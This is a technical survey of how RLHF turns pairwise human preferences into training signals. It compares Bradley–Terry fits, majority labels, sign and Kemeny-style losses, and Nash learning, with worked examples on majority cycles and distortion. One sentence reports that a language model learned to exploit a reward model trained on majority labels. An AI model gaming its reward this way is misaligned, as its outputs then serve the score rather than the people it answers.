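| 1 | 36.0% | 36.4% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 46.6% | 31.5% | 21.7% |
| 25 | 71.6% | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| 101 | 96.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

With one label per pair, the fit satisfies the theorem every time and still ranks b first slightly more often than a, the population's Condorcet winner. (In the remaining 3.6% of cases c comes first.)

Adding responses makes this worse. The expected number of wins for x is the sum of its win rates, which is its Borda score. As the number of responses grows, the difference between two alternatives' expected wins grows in proportion to that number, while the random variation grows only with its square root. One label per pair therefore reproduces the population's Borda ranking more and more reliably. This does not contradict the theorem, because the population's Condorcet winner will rarely win all its labels. In the earlier example with ten alternatives,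 a beats each of its nine rivals 51% of the time, so it would win all nine of its labels in about 0.2% of datasets.

If one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, and so supplies the label for every pair, the fit reproduces that person's ranking, which may be unlike anyone else's. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI paper that collected labels this way, with labellers ranking between four and nine responses at a time.

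A neural reward model also does not treat each prompt separately. A thousand similar prompts with one label each act much like one prompt with a thousand labels, so the model pools the conflicting answers again. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that deployed reward models follow majorities. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement "largely incidental" and name the need for many more labellers as the main limitation of their method.

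### Counting contradicted choices

Aouad and colleagues avoid the need for several labels per pair by changing the loss. Their sign estimator chooses the scores that contradict the fewest choices. It uses the 0–1 loss from classification theory, so a choice of x over y adds 1 to the loss if y has the higher score and 0 if x does, however large the difference.

Suppose x beats y in a share P(x, y) of comparisons. Ranking x higher contradicts a share 1 − P(x, y) of the choices, and ranking y higher contradicts P(x, y). Going against the majority therefore costs an extra |2P(x, y) − 1|. If q(x, y) is the share of all comparisons that are between x and y, the expected loss of r exceeds the loss of a perfect majority ranking by

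Σ q(x, y) · |2P(x, y) − 1|,

summed over the pairs that r ranks against the majority. Under symmetric heterogeneity the majorities follow average utility, so the average utility has no such pairs and its excess is zero. Any other scores with the minimum loss must also agree with the majority on every pair that annotators compare, apart from ties. They therefore have the same order as average utility.

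The frequencies q(x, y) affect the size of the excess but not where it is zero. In the example of twenty people, changing how often annotators compared b with c could reverse the fitted order of a and b. Under the 0–1 loss, the fitted order is a, b, c for any positive counts. This holds only if the reward model can represent the majority ranking. If it can't, it must contradict some majorities, and the frequencies help determine which ones.

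For linear rewards, the estimator recovers the direction of the average preference vector if the feature differences are varied enough. In the earlier population where half the annotators dislike flattery and half like it, the estimator correctly gives flattery a weight of zero. The 0–1 loss cannot determine the vector's length, because doubling every score doesn't change which choices the scores contradict. Aouad and colleagues point out that this is harmless for linear rewards, since rescaling them is equivalent to changing how strongly training favours high scores. For other rewards, the ranking of responses alone doesn't determine the resulting language model, except in the limit where the model always gives its highest-scoring response.

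Symmetry is essential. When 70% of annotators mildly favour a new option and 30% have much more to lose, the sign estimator, majority labels and the ordinary fit all pick the new option.

### Why it needs more data

Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and the average preference vector shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of choices. Halving this angle therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

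The exponent comes from comparing a penalty with a source of noise. Let α be the angle between a candidate vector and the average vector.

1. The two vectors disagree on a share of pairs roughly proportional to α. These are pairs with nearly equal average utilities, so their majorities are thin, with margins also roughly proportional to α. The excess loss is therefore proportional to α².
2. In a sample of n choices, only the roughly nα choices on those pairs can make the candidate look better than it is. Their random variation, as a share of n, is about √(α/n).
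3. The candidate can win by luck as long as the noise exceeds the excess loss. The two are equal when α² = √(α/n), which gives α = n^(−1/3).

A smooth loss has less noise near the right answer, of order α/√n, so the same comparison gives a rate of n^(−1/2). The sign estimator is more robust but converges more slowly than the logistic fit, which may converge to the wrong vector. Methods that try to recover the whole distribution of preferences in comparable generality have rates closer to n^(−1/d) with d features, which is too slow to be practical for a language model.

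The constant in the bound could still be very large. It depends on how often the two responses in a comparison have similar features, which may almost never happen when there are thousands of features.

### Making the loss trainable

Gradient descent can't minimise the 0–1 loss directly. A small change in the scores usually leaves the number of contradicted choices the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

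The standard remedy in classification is a convex surrogate, a bowl-shaped loss that is easier to minimise. The logistic loss is one such surrogate, and minimising it gives the ordinary fit again. Surrogates are usually justified because they favour the right answer for each case taken separately, and the logistic fit does always follow the majority on a single pair. But a single utility function has to fit all the pairs at once, and a convex loss penalises large errors more than small ones, so clear majorities can again outweigh narrow ones. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − g), where g is the chosen alternative's score minus the rejected one's. In the 60%, 60% and 91% example, it gives a and b equal scores instead of putting b above a.

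Aouad and colleagues instead replace the step with a steep curve. The loss for each choice is σ(−λg), up to a constant and a change of scale, and λ rises during training so that the curve approaches a step. The loss for contradicting a choice levels off at 1, so no single pair can dominate by having a large gap.

The ranking depends on how steep the curve is. If the scores have a fixed scale and λ is small, the curve is nearly a straight line, and the best scores are proportional to each alternative's wins minus its losses. If every pair is compared equally often, these scores give the Borda ranking, so b comes first in the example. When the three scores have mean 0 and mean square 1, a ranks above b only when λ exceeds about 0.65.

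A steep curve also has a tiny gradient wherever the gap is large, even for pairs ranked in the wrong order, so training can get stuck. Raising λ gradually makes this less likely, but training is still not guaranteed to find the minimum to which the theorem applies.

### The experiment with simulated personas

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their population was 200 "digital twins", personas based on real Americans' answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's survey answers and recorded its probability of preferring each response. They then fitted a preference vector for each persona to these probabilities, using 2,880 features from another language model. The target was the mean of the 200 vectors. They generated training choices by sampling personas and adding Bradley–Terry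 noise.

| Variance of preferences | Angle to target, standard fit | Angle to target, sign estimator | Disagreement, standard fit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

Disagreement is the share of pairs that the estimate and the target rank differently. The personas' preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the improvement did not depend on the theorem's main assumption.

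The sign estimator also did better than a mixture method, which sorts users into K groups and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each. Unlike the sign estimator, the mixture method needs to know which choices came from the same person. With two groups, it did better than the standard fit. With three or five, it did worse than with two, perhaps because each group had less data or because the algorithm settled on a poor solution.

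These results come from GPT-4o-mini playing 200 people. The model's probabilities for two personas differed by only about 10 percentage points on average, and real annotators may disagree more, or about different things. The 41.6° angle is still large, but some of it, like some of the standard fit's 63.2°, is probably sampling error, which is hard to avoid with 2,880 weights. The drop in disagreement, from about one pair in nine to one in twelve, is a better guide to what a developer would gain.

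### Ranking without utilities

*Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) applies the same principle directly to rankings. Its method, MASTER, searches for the order that agrees with as many of the raters' comparisons as possible, without using utilities or a noise model. It adapts the maximum score estimator, an econometric method for yes-or-no outcomes that also counts correct signs.

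Their guarantees assume that all raters lean towards the same alternative in each pair, though some may lean more strongly than others. This excludes the polarising alternative discussed earlier. But the expected number of agreements depends only on pooled choices, so with enough data the best order is the majority ranking whenever majority preferences form a ranking, even if individual raters disagree.

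There are n! possible orders, so an exact search is infeasible. Zhang and Chen start from a smoothed version of the problem, which uses the same curve as the sign estimator, and then try every rearrangement of three neighbours at a time. They prove that the search doesn't have to find the best order, because any order that agrees with the data at least as well as the true one has the same guarantee as the best one. In their simulations, the search found such an order more than 95% of the time.

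Their simulations also measure what the method costs when the Bradley–Terry model is true. With 100 items and 10,000 comparisons, the share of pairs in the wrong order was:

| How the data arose | Bradley–Terry fit | MASTER |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates vary at random between 55% and 95% | 6.4% | 2.3% |
| Win rates are higher within two groups of items than between them | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| The Bradley–Terry model is true | 3.8% | 6.5% |

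When the Bradley–Terry model is right, the size of a majority gives information about the order of the alternatives, and a method that ignores it makes more mistakes. A developer choosing between these losses is therefore partly guessing how badly the model fits.

Professional tennis results show the evidence each method uses. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks Andy Roddick fifth and Lleyton Hewitt eleventh, and MASTER swaps them. Zhang and Chen attribute Roddick's high Bradley–Terry score to his five wins in nine matches against Novak Djokovic, whom both methods rank first. They prefer their own order because Roddick lost most of his matches against Andre Agassi and Juan Martín del Potro, who rank just below fifth.

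### Losses named after voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, treat the choice of loss as a choice of voting rule and design two losses for gradient training. Their "soft Kemeny" loss is σ(−g/τ), the same curve that Aouad and colleagues use, with τ = 1/λ. They prove that as τ shrinks, the scores that minimize the loss give a Kemeny ranking, which is a ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. If the reward model cannot represent such a ranking, the scores give the nearest one it can.

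Their "soft Copeland" loss for each choice is

−tanh(β · (σ(g/τ) − 1/2)) + (ν/2) · g²,

where β sets how quickly the first term levels off, and the quadratic term, with a small positive ν, keeps the scores finite. For a single pair, they prove that the best gap has the same sign as the majority. Their second theorem says that a soft count of wins approaches the Copeland count. But the wins it counts are those implied by the model's own scores, so it doesn't establish that the fit follows the Copeland ranking of the annotators' majorities.

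The loss does not generally give the Copeland ranking unless the developer first replaces the choices with majority labels. When the first term is very steep, it approaches −1 if the scores rank the chosen alternative higher and +1 if they rank it lower, so minimising the loss gives the Kemeny ranking. When the first term is nearly linear over the relevant score gaps, the loss becomes a least-squares fit to the pairwise margins, which gives the Borda ranking if every pair is compared equally often. Changing the loss's settings moves it between these two rules.

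In tests with five to nine artificial alternatives, An and colleagues found that the soft Copeland loss usually selected the Copeland winner when majorities were stable but became erratic near ties. The Kemeny and Copeland rules both rank a Condorcet winner first when one exists, so such tests only partly distinguish the two rules. In mixtures of differing preferences, the soft Kemeny loss always ranked a Condorcet winner first, while the Bradley–Terry fit often did not.

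### What happens in a cycle

The rules differ most when majorities form a cycle. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 80% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. With equal counts,

- the Bradley–Terry fit gives b, a, c, because b has the highest average win rate;
- majority labels give a three-way tie, because each alternative wins once;
- the 0–1 loss gives a, b, c, because this order contradicts only the narrowest majority.

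The tie ignores the difference between an 80% majority and a 55% one, and it breaks if a developer adds a copy of c, because b then beats both versions and comes first. The 0–1 loss uses the sizes of the majorities, but if all three are equal, the order a, b, c has the same loss as the two other orders that contradict one majority each. Which of them the reward model learns then depends on chance features of training, and RLHF would push the language model towards an arbitrary one of the three alternatives. The Bradley–Terry fit at least gives them equal scores in that case.

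How often this matters depends on the number of responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2025 result that even with three annotators, the chance of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe the same work as showing that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows, but adding annotators alone is not enough. When a very large group ranks three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is only about 9%.

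### Measurements on human data

Zhang and Chen compared MASTER with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, on a survey in which 5,000 people each ranked 10 of 100 kinds of sushi. The two orders were similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and both put chu-toro and toro, two fatty cuts of tuna, in the top two places. But maguro, ordinary tuna, came third with Plackett–Luce and eighth with MASTER, so the choice of loss can move a popular item several places in real data. An average of about 45 people ranked each pair, so many of the majorities are too narrow to be sure of.

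For language-model responses, researchers have mostly measured accuracy on pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets. Annotators' preferences clearly diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Most disagreements came from matters such as length, complexity or ambiguous prompts, which suggests differences in taste more than mistakes.

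They trained Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and on all individual labels, then tested how often each model agreed with individual annotators on 500 new pairs. The model trained on majority labels agreed 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for the model trained on all labels. With 500 test pairs, differences this small could be chance. Training on majority labels also made the model more decisive on MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, where it gave its preferred response an average win probability of 66%, compared with 58% after training on all labels.

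Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, made a similar comparison between majority labels and vote shares, using two public benchmarks:

| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, vote shares | Accuracy, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
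| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

Majority labels were better in one of four cases and made the predicted probabilities less accurate in three. When Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models for reinforcement learning, the one trained on majority labels deteriorated quickly because the language model learned to exploit it. This evidence is indirect because they judged quality with another reward model, but it is consistent with the larger score gaps that majority labels produce.

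Small panels also make the majority itself unreliable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in a dataset with two experts per item, the experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention decided the "majority" on about half the items.

None of the language-model comparisons tests the reversal. MultiPref has two responses per prompt, and with two alternatives the ordinary fit and the majority-label fit always rank the responses the same way unless shared weights make them differ. Accuracy on such pairs is therefore weak evidence of whether majority labels would restore the right order among three or more responses to the same prompt.

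## Choosing a policy from pairwise preferences without a fitted utility

A reward model affects users only through the language model trained on it. The trained model's probabilities over responses are its policy, and the starting model's probabilities are the base policy. In the idealised RLHF formula, the effect of a reversal grows exponentially with k, the strength of training.

In the polarising example, b's fitted score is 0.271 higher than a's, although a's average utility is 0.2 higher than b's. With k = 10, using the fitted scores multiplies the odds of b over a by about 15, whereas using the average utilities would multiply the odds of a over b by about 7.4. If the base policy gives all three alternatives equal probability, the trained model returns b 94% of the time and a 6% of the time. With the average utilities as scores, it would return a 88% of the time.

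Training on the fitted scores still helps at first because it makes c rare. The average utility of the model's responses rises from 0.73 before training to a peak of about 1.02 near k = 7. Beyond that, stronger training lowers it towards 1, the average utility of b, as b replaces a. If the average utilities were used as scores instead, the average utility of the responses would keep rising towards 1.2.

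Training on majority labels can correct the ranking, but the reward model still gives each response a single score. Another approach drops the scores and chooses the policy directly from the pairwise win rates.

### A game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to a prompt over another. It can represent any set of win rates, including those that form a majority cycle. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns each pair's true win rate regardless of how often annotators compare that pair, so the choice of pairs no longer changes the ranking. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on pairs that annotators rarely compare.

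Pairwise predictions alone don't determine which response to give, so Munos and colleagues define a game in which two players each choose a policy and draw one response from it. Each player's payoff is the probability that an annotator prefers their response to the other player's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy if the other doesn't. Because the game is symmetric and the payoffs always sum to 1, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any other policy.

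Voting theorists already knew this solution as the "maximal lottery". Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with introducing it and Peter Fishburn with developing it systematically. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning gives the same result, provided that indifferent annotators choose at random. They favour maximal lotteries partly because a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt shows that they are the only rule with random outcomes that satisfies suitable versions of Arrow's conditions.

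### A Condorcet winner gets all the probability

The margin by which x beats y is A(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(y, x). If a is a Condorcet winner, A(a, y) is positive for every other y. A policy that always returns a therefore never has a negative expected margin against any policy, so it is an equilibrium policy.

It is also the only one. Let p be any policy, and let its opponent always return a. The expected margin of p is then

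−Σ p(y) · A(a, y), summed over every y other than a.

This is negative if p gives any probability to a response other than a. But an equilibrium policy cannot have a negative expected margin against any opponent, so p must always return a.

The game therefore selects *a* in the polarising example and blue in the colour example. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example on Gemma 2 2B with a self-play method from the same family as Nash learning. Unlike the reward-trained model, the model trained this way returned blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

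Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how far the payoffs can depart from the true win rates without losing this property. They prove that a transformation of the win rates preserves it exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every rate below one half maps to less than the value for one half.
- Every rate above one half maps to at least that value.

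A preference model that misjudges the size of every majority but gets all the directions right will therefore still lead to the Condorcet winner.

When a majority is narrow, it is hard to learn which alternative it prefers. In the polarising example, a beats b only 50.4% of the time, but the game still assigns probability 1 to a. If a's share fell just below one half, b would become the Condorcet winner and get probability 1 instead. A small error in the preference model can therefore move all the probability from one alternative to the other.

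### Mixtures in a cycle

Without a Condorcet winner or any ties, every equilibrium mixes at least three responses. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The mixture must break even against each alternative. Against a, it gains from c and loses from b, so

p(c) · A(c, a) = p(b) · A(a, b).

The other two alternatives give similar equations, and together they make each alternative's probability proportional to the margin between the other two:

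p(a) : p(b) : p(c) = A(b, c) : A(c, a) : A(a, b).

| a beats b | b beats c | c beats a | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 80% | 55% | 66.7% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 60% | 90% | 55% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 18.2% |

The first row is the three-voter cycle from the beginning. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on preferences from a population like this, the model trained by self-play chose each colour about a third of the time. The reward-trained model settled on green, although the preferences did not favour it.

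The second row is the unequal cycle for which the Bradley–Terry fit ranks b first, but the game gives b the lowest probability. In the third row, b beats c more often than in the second, yet b's probability falls. This is because the mixture has to break even against c, and when b does better against c, a smaller probability on b is enough. The game therefore lacks the kind of monotonicity that Noothigattu and colleagues value in the Bradley–Terry fit.

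Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than a reward model to small changes in the population. In their example, three types of annotator produce a preference cycle. If the types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, the equilibrium probabilities of the three responses are 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. These probabilities change smoothly with the shares, but the response with the highest fitted score changes abruptly when the first type's share passes one third.

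The mixture changes smoothly only while the cycle lasts. Suppose c's majority over a in the second row of the table shrinks towards 50%. The mixture approaches 75% a and 25% c, then jumps to 100% a once a majority prefers a to c.

In a larger cycle, the equilibrium may give some responses no probability. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give an example of a four-response cycle where the unique equilibrium returns three responses with equal probability and never returns the fourth. They also prove that, without ties, the equilibrium uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability of that response and its copies, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can change the mixture,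 however similar they are to the original.

### How likely are cycles?

Liu and colleagues prove that a reward function can agree with every pairwise majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. They then estimate how often cycles occur under impartial culture, the assumption that each annotator independently picks a ranking uniformly at random.

With at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses, n, grows. But a Condorcet winner can still exist when there is a cycle among lower-ranked responses. The chance that the equilibrium is mixed depends on the chance that no Condorcet winner exists, which also approaches 1, but more slowly. Up to logarithmic factors, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks like n^(−1/2) with three annotators, n^(−2/3) with five, and 1/n with any even number.

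Cycles are much rarer with only three responses. Under impartial culture, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three annotators and rises towards the earlier figure of about 9% as the number of annotators grows. Liu and colleagues report about 6%, but they assume that every way of dividing the population among the six possible rankings is equally likely.

For very large groups, Liu and colleagues repeat a 1973 formula by Jean-Marie Blin for the chance of a cycle, 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). For three responses this is 25%, nearly three times the correct limit. The formula treats pairwise majorities as independent, but majorities on pairs that share a response are correlated. Under impartial culture, someone who prefers x to y also prefers x to z two thirds of the time, because x is likely to be high in their ranking. Their own theorems for small groups don't rely on this formula.

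Impartial culture describes most prompts poorly because it implies that no response is better than any other on average, so an accurate answer has no advantage over nonsense. Liu and colleagues defend it for subjective questions, where preferences may be close to uniform. Even there, people's rankings usually share some structure, such as a common political dimension, which makes cycles less likely. The results also concern majorities within a small panel, and a panel of three can produce a cycle when the whole population would not.

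### Training towards the equilibrium

At each training step, the language model generates a response and an opponent generates another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first response wins. Choosing the opponent is difficult because, if the model plays against its current self, training can cycle when the preferences are cyclic. For example, if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, a policy that favours a can increase its reward by shifting to c, then to b, then back to a.

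For standard learning rules, the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites a 2018 result that the latest policy diverges under multiplicative weights, a common update rule for games. Using the average would require storing and sampling from many versions of a large language model.

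Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the base policy. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium when training includes a penalty of weight τ on distance from the base policy. After T steps, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.01, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 800,000 steps, though actual convergence may be faster. The proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted freely, which is not true of a neural network.

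*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that methods whose latest policy converges often add a second penalty, which discourages moving far from the previous policy but makes sampling harder. Pairwise comparison also requires more evaluations. A reward model can rank 16 responses with 16 evaluations, but a preference model has to evaluate 120 pairs.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid a separate training loop for the opponent. The opponent's best reply to a fixed policy π can be calculated by reweighting the base probability of each response y by exp(−P(π, y)/τ), where P(π, y) is the rate at which π beats y. They sample from this distribution by drawing responses from the base policy and rejecting some of them. The acceptance test in their printed algorithm appears to have its inequality reversed, which would favour responses that π beats easily. For a response that π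 beats half the time, the correct test would have an acceptance probability of exp(−1/(2τ)), or 0.7% for τ = 0.1, so sampling could be slow. They report that after training on 2,048 prompts, Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, won 60.55% of comparisons with its untrained version.

Munos and colleagues compared several methods on a text summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat a reward-trained model 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play won 48.9% of the time, and a model trained only against the fixed base policy won 14.8%. They caution that the reward and preference models may have differed in quality, and they did not tune the methods carefully. The experiment is better evidence that the choice of training opponent matters than that game-based methods outperform reward-based ones.

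### What regularisation changes

With the penalty for moving away from the base policy, the game always has a unique equilibrium, even when the original game has several. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. At this equilibrium, the new probability of x is proportional to

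(base probability of x) · exp(P(x, π)/τ),

where P(x, π) is x's win rate against the trained policy itself.

This formula implies that the reversal can return when τ is large. The trained policy then stays close to the base policy, so P(x, π) is nearly x's average win rate against base responses, and training favours the responses with the highest Borda scores, as reward-based training does. A Condorcet winner becomes dominant only when τ is small enough that responses are compared mainly with those the trained policy has come to favour, rather than with typical base responses.

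In the polarising example with equal base probabilities, b remains more likely than a unless τ is below about 0.038. At τ = 0.01, the model returns a with probability 59% and b with probability 41%. Because a's majority over b is thin, τ must fall to about 0.0008 for a to reach 99%. When the majorities are clearer, a can be the most likely response under a stronger penalty. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 91%, this happens once τ falls below about 0.58.

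### How much average utility can each method lose?

Gölz and colleagues compare the methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a method obtains. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that an annotator chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A higher β means less noise in the annotator's choices. In the Bradley–Terry units used so far, β is the largest possible gap between two utilities, and it is unrelated to the training strength k.

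With unlimited data and no constraint to stay near the base policy, the distortion of the maximal lottery is exactly

ρ = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

The lottery's worst-case distortion equals the earlier lower bound for methods that use one choice per person, so no such method has a better worst case. Reward-based training then selects the alternative with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is at most ρ², and for large β it is at least about β, twice that of the lottery.

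If an annotator has a 1% chance of choosing their worst possible alternative over their best, β is about 4.6 and ρ is about 2.34. The lottery then guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility, while the proved guarantee for Borda is 18%.

The proof for the lottery is short. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. For utilities between 0 and 1, the curve's shape implies

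P(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ β · [L · ū(x) − ℓ · ū(y)],

where ū is average utility. Now let the lottery supply x and the best possible policy supply y. The lottery wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The lottery's average utility is therefore at least ℓ/L times the best, and L/ℓ = ρ. The bound for Borda uses the same inequality twice, because it compares both the Borda winner and the best alternative with a third party, the average opponent.

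The difference becomes much larger when the policy has to stay near the base policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training can then grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning never exceeds ρ. The following version of their example uses β = 10 and gives utilities in Bradley–Terry units:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% of annotators | 1 | 0 | 10 |
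| 0.02% of annotators | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.000 | 0.002 | 9.998 |

Here a beats b 73% of the time, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.025% of the time against 0.022%). If the data collector draws c more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, comparisons with c dominate the fit, which then ranks b above a. This does harm if the base policy almost never produces c and the constraint prevents training from making c common. Training then can't settle on c and has to choose mainly between a and b, and it favours b, whose average utility is 500 times lower than a's. Nash learning compares a with b directly and favours a.

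This example requires extremely uneven sampling. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the compared responses come from the base policy, which is a natural way to collect data. They show that the distortion of reward-based training has no upper bound, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently.

The guarantee for Nash learning also holds when a penalty replaces the fixed constraint, but the benchmark becomes the best policy no further from the base policy than the trained one. A method that never changed the base policy would score perfectly against this benchmark, so a strong penalty makes the guarantee easy to meet.

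### Neglected preferences and random answers

A distortion bound limits the loss from ignoring strength of preference but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier population, 70% value a new option at 1, 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the default at 0. The new option wins 51.2% of choices, so the game always selects it.

How bad this looks depends on where each person's utility scale starts. Setting everyone's worst alternative to 0 gives average utilities of 3 for the default and 0.7 for the new option, a ratio of 4.3, close to the limit of 5.0 for β = 10. Adding 10 to every utility instead gives 10 and 7.7, a ratio of 1.3. People make the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from their choices which ratio is right.

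Randomizing also has drawbacks. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 80% and 55%, a model that always returned a would lose to c 55% of the time. Mixing removes this 5-point disadvantage but gives b to one user in nine, although 60% of comparisons favour a over b. Two people who ask the same question can also get conflicting answers, which may be acceptable for a favourite colour but not for advice they must both act on. The random draw doesn't depend on who is asking, so it doesn't match answers to the people who prefer them.

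Liu and colleagues present mixed equilibria as a way to preserve minority preferences, but this benefit appears only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the game returns that response every time, and the other 40% never see theirs. Shi and colleagues examine whether different payoffs could make the model's output match a target mix of responses. They prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the win rates and can be learned from data guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to that mix, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
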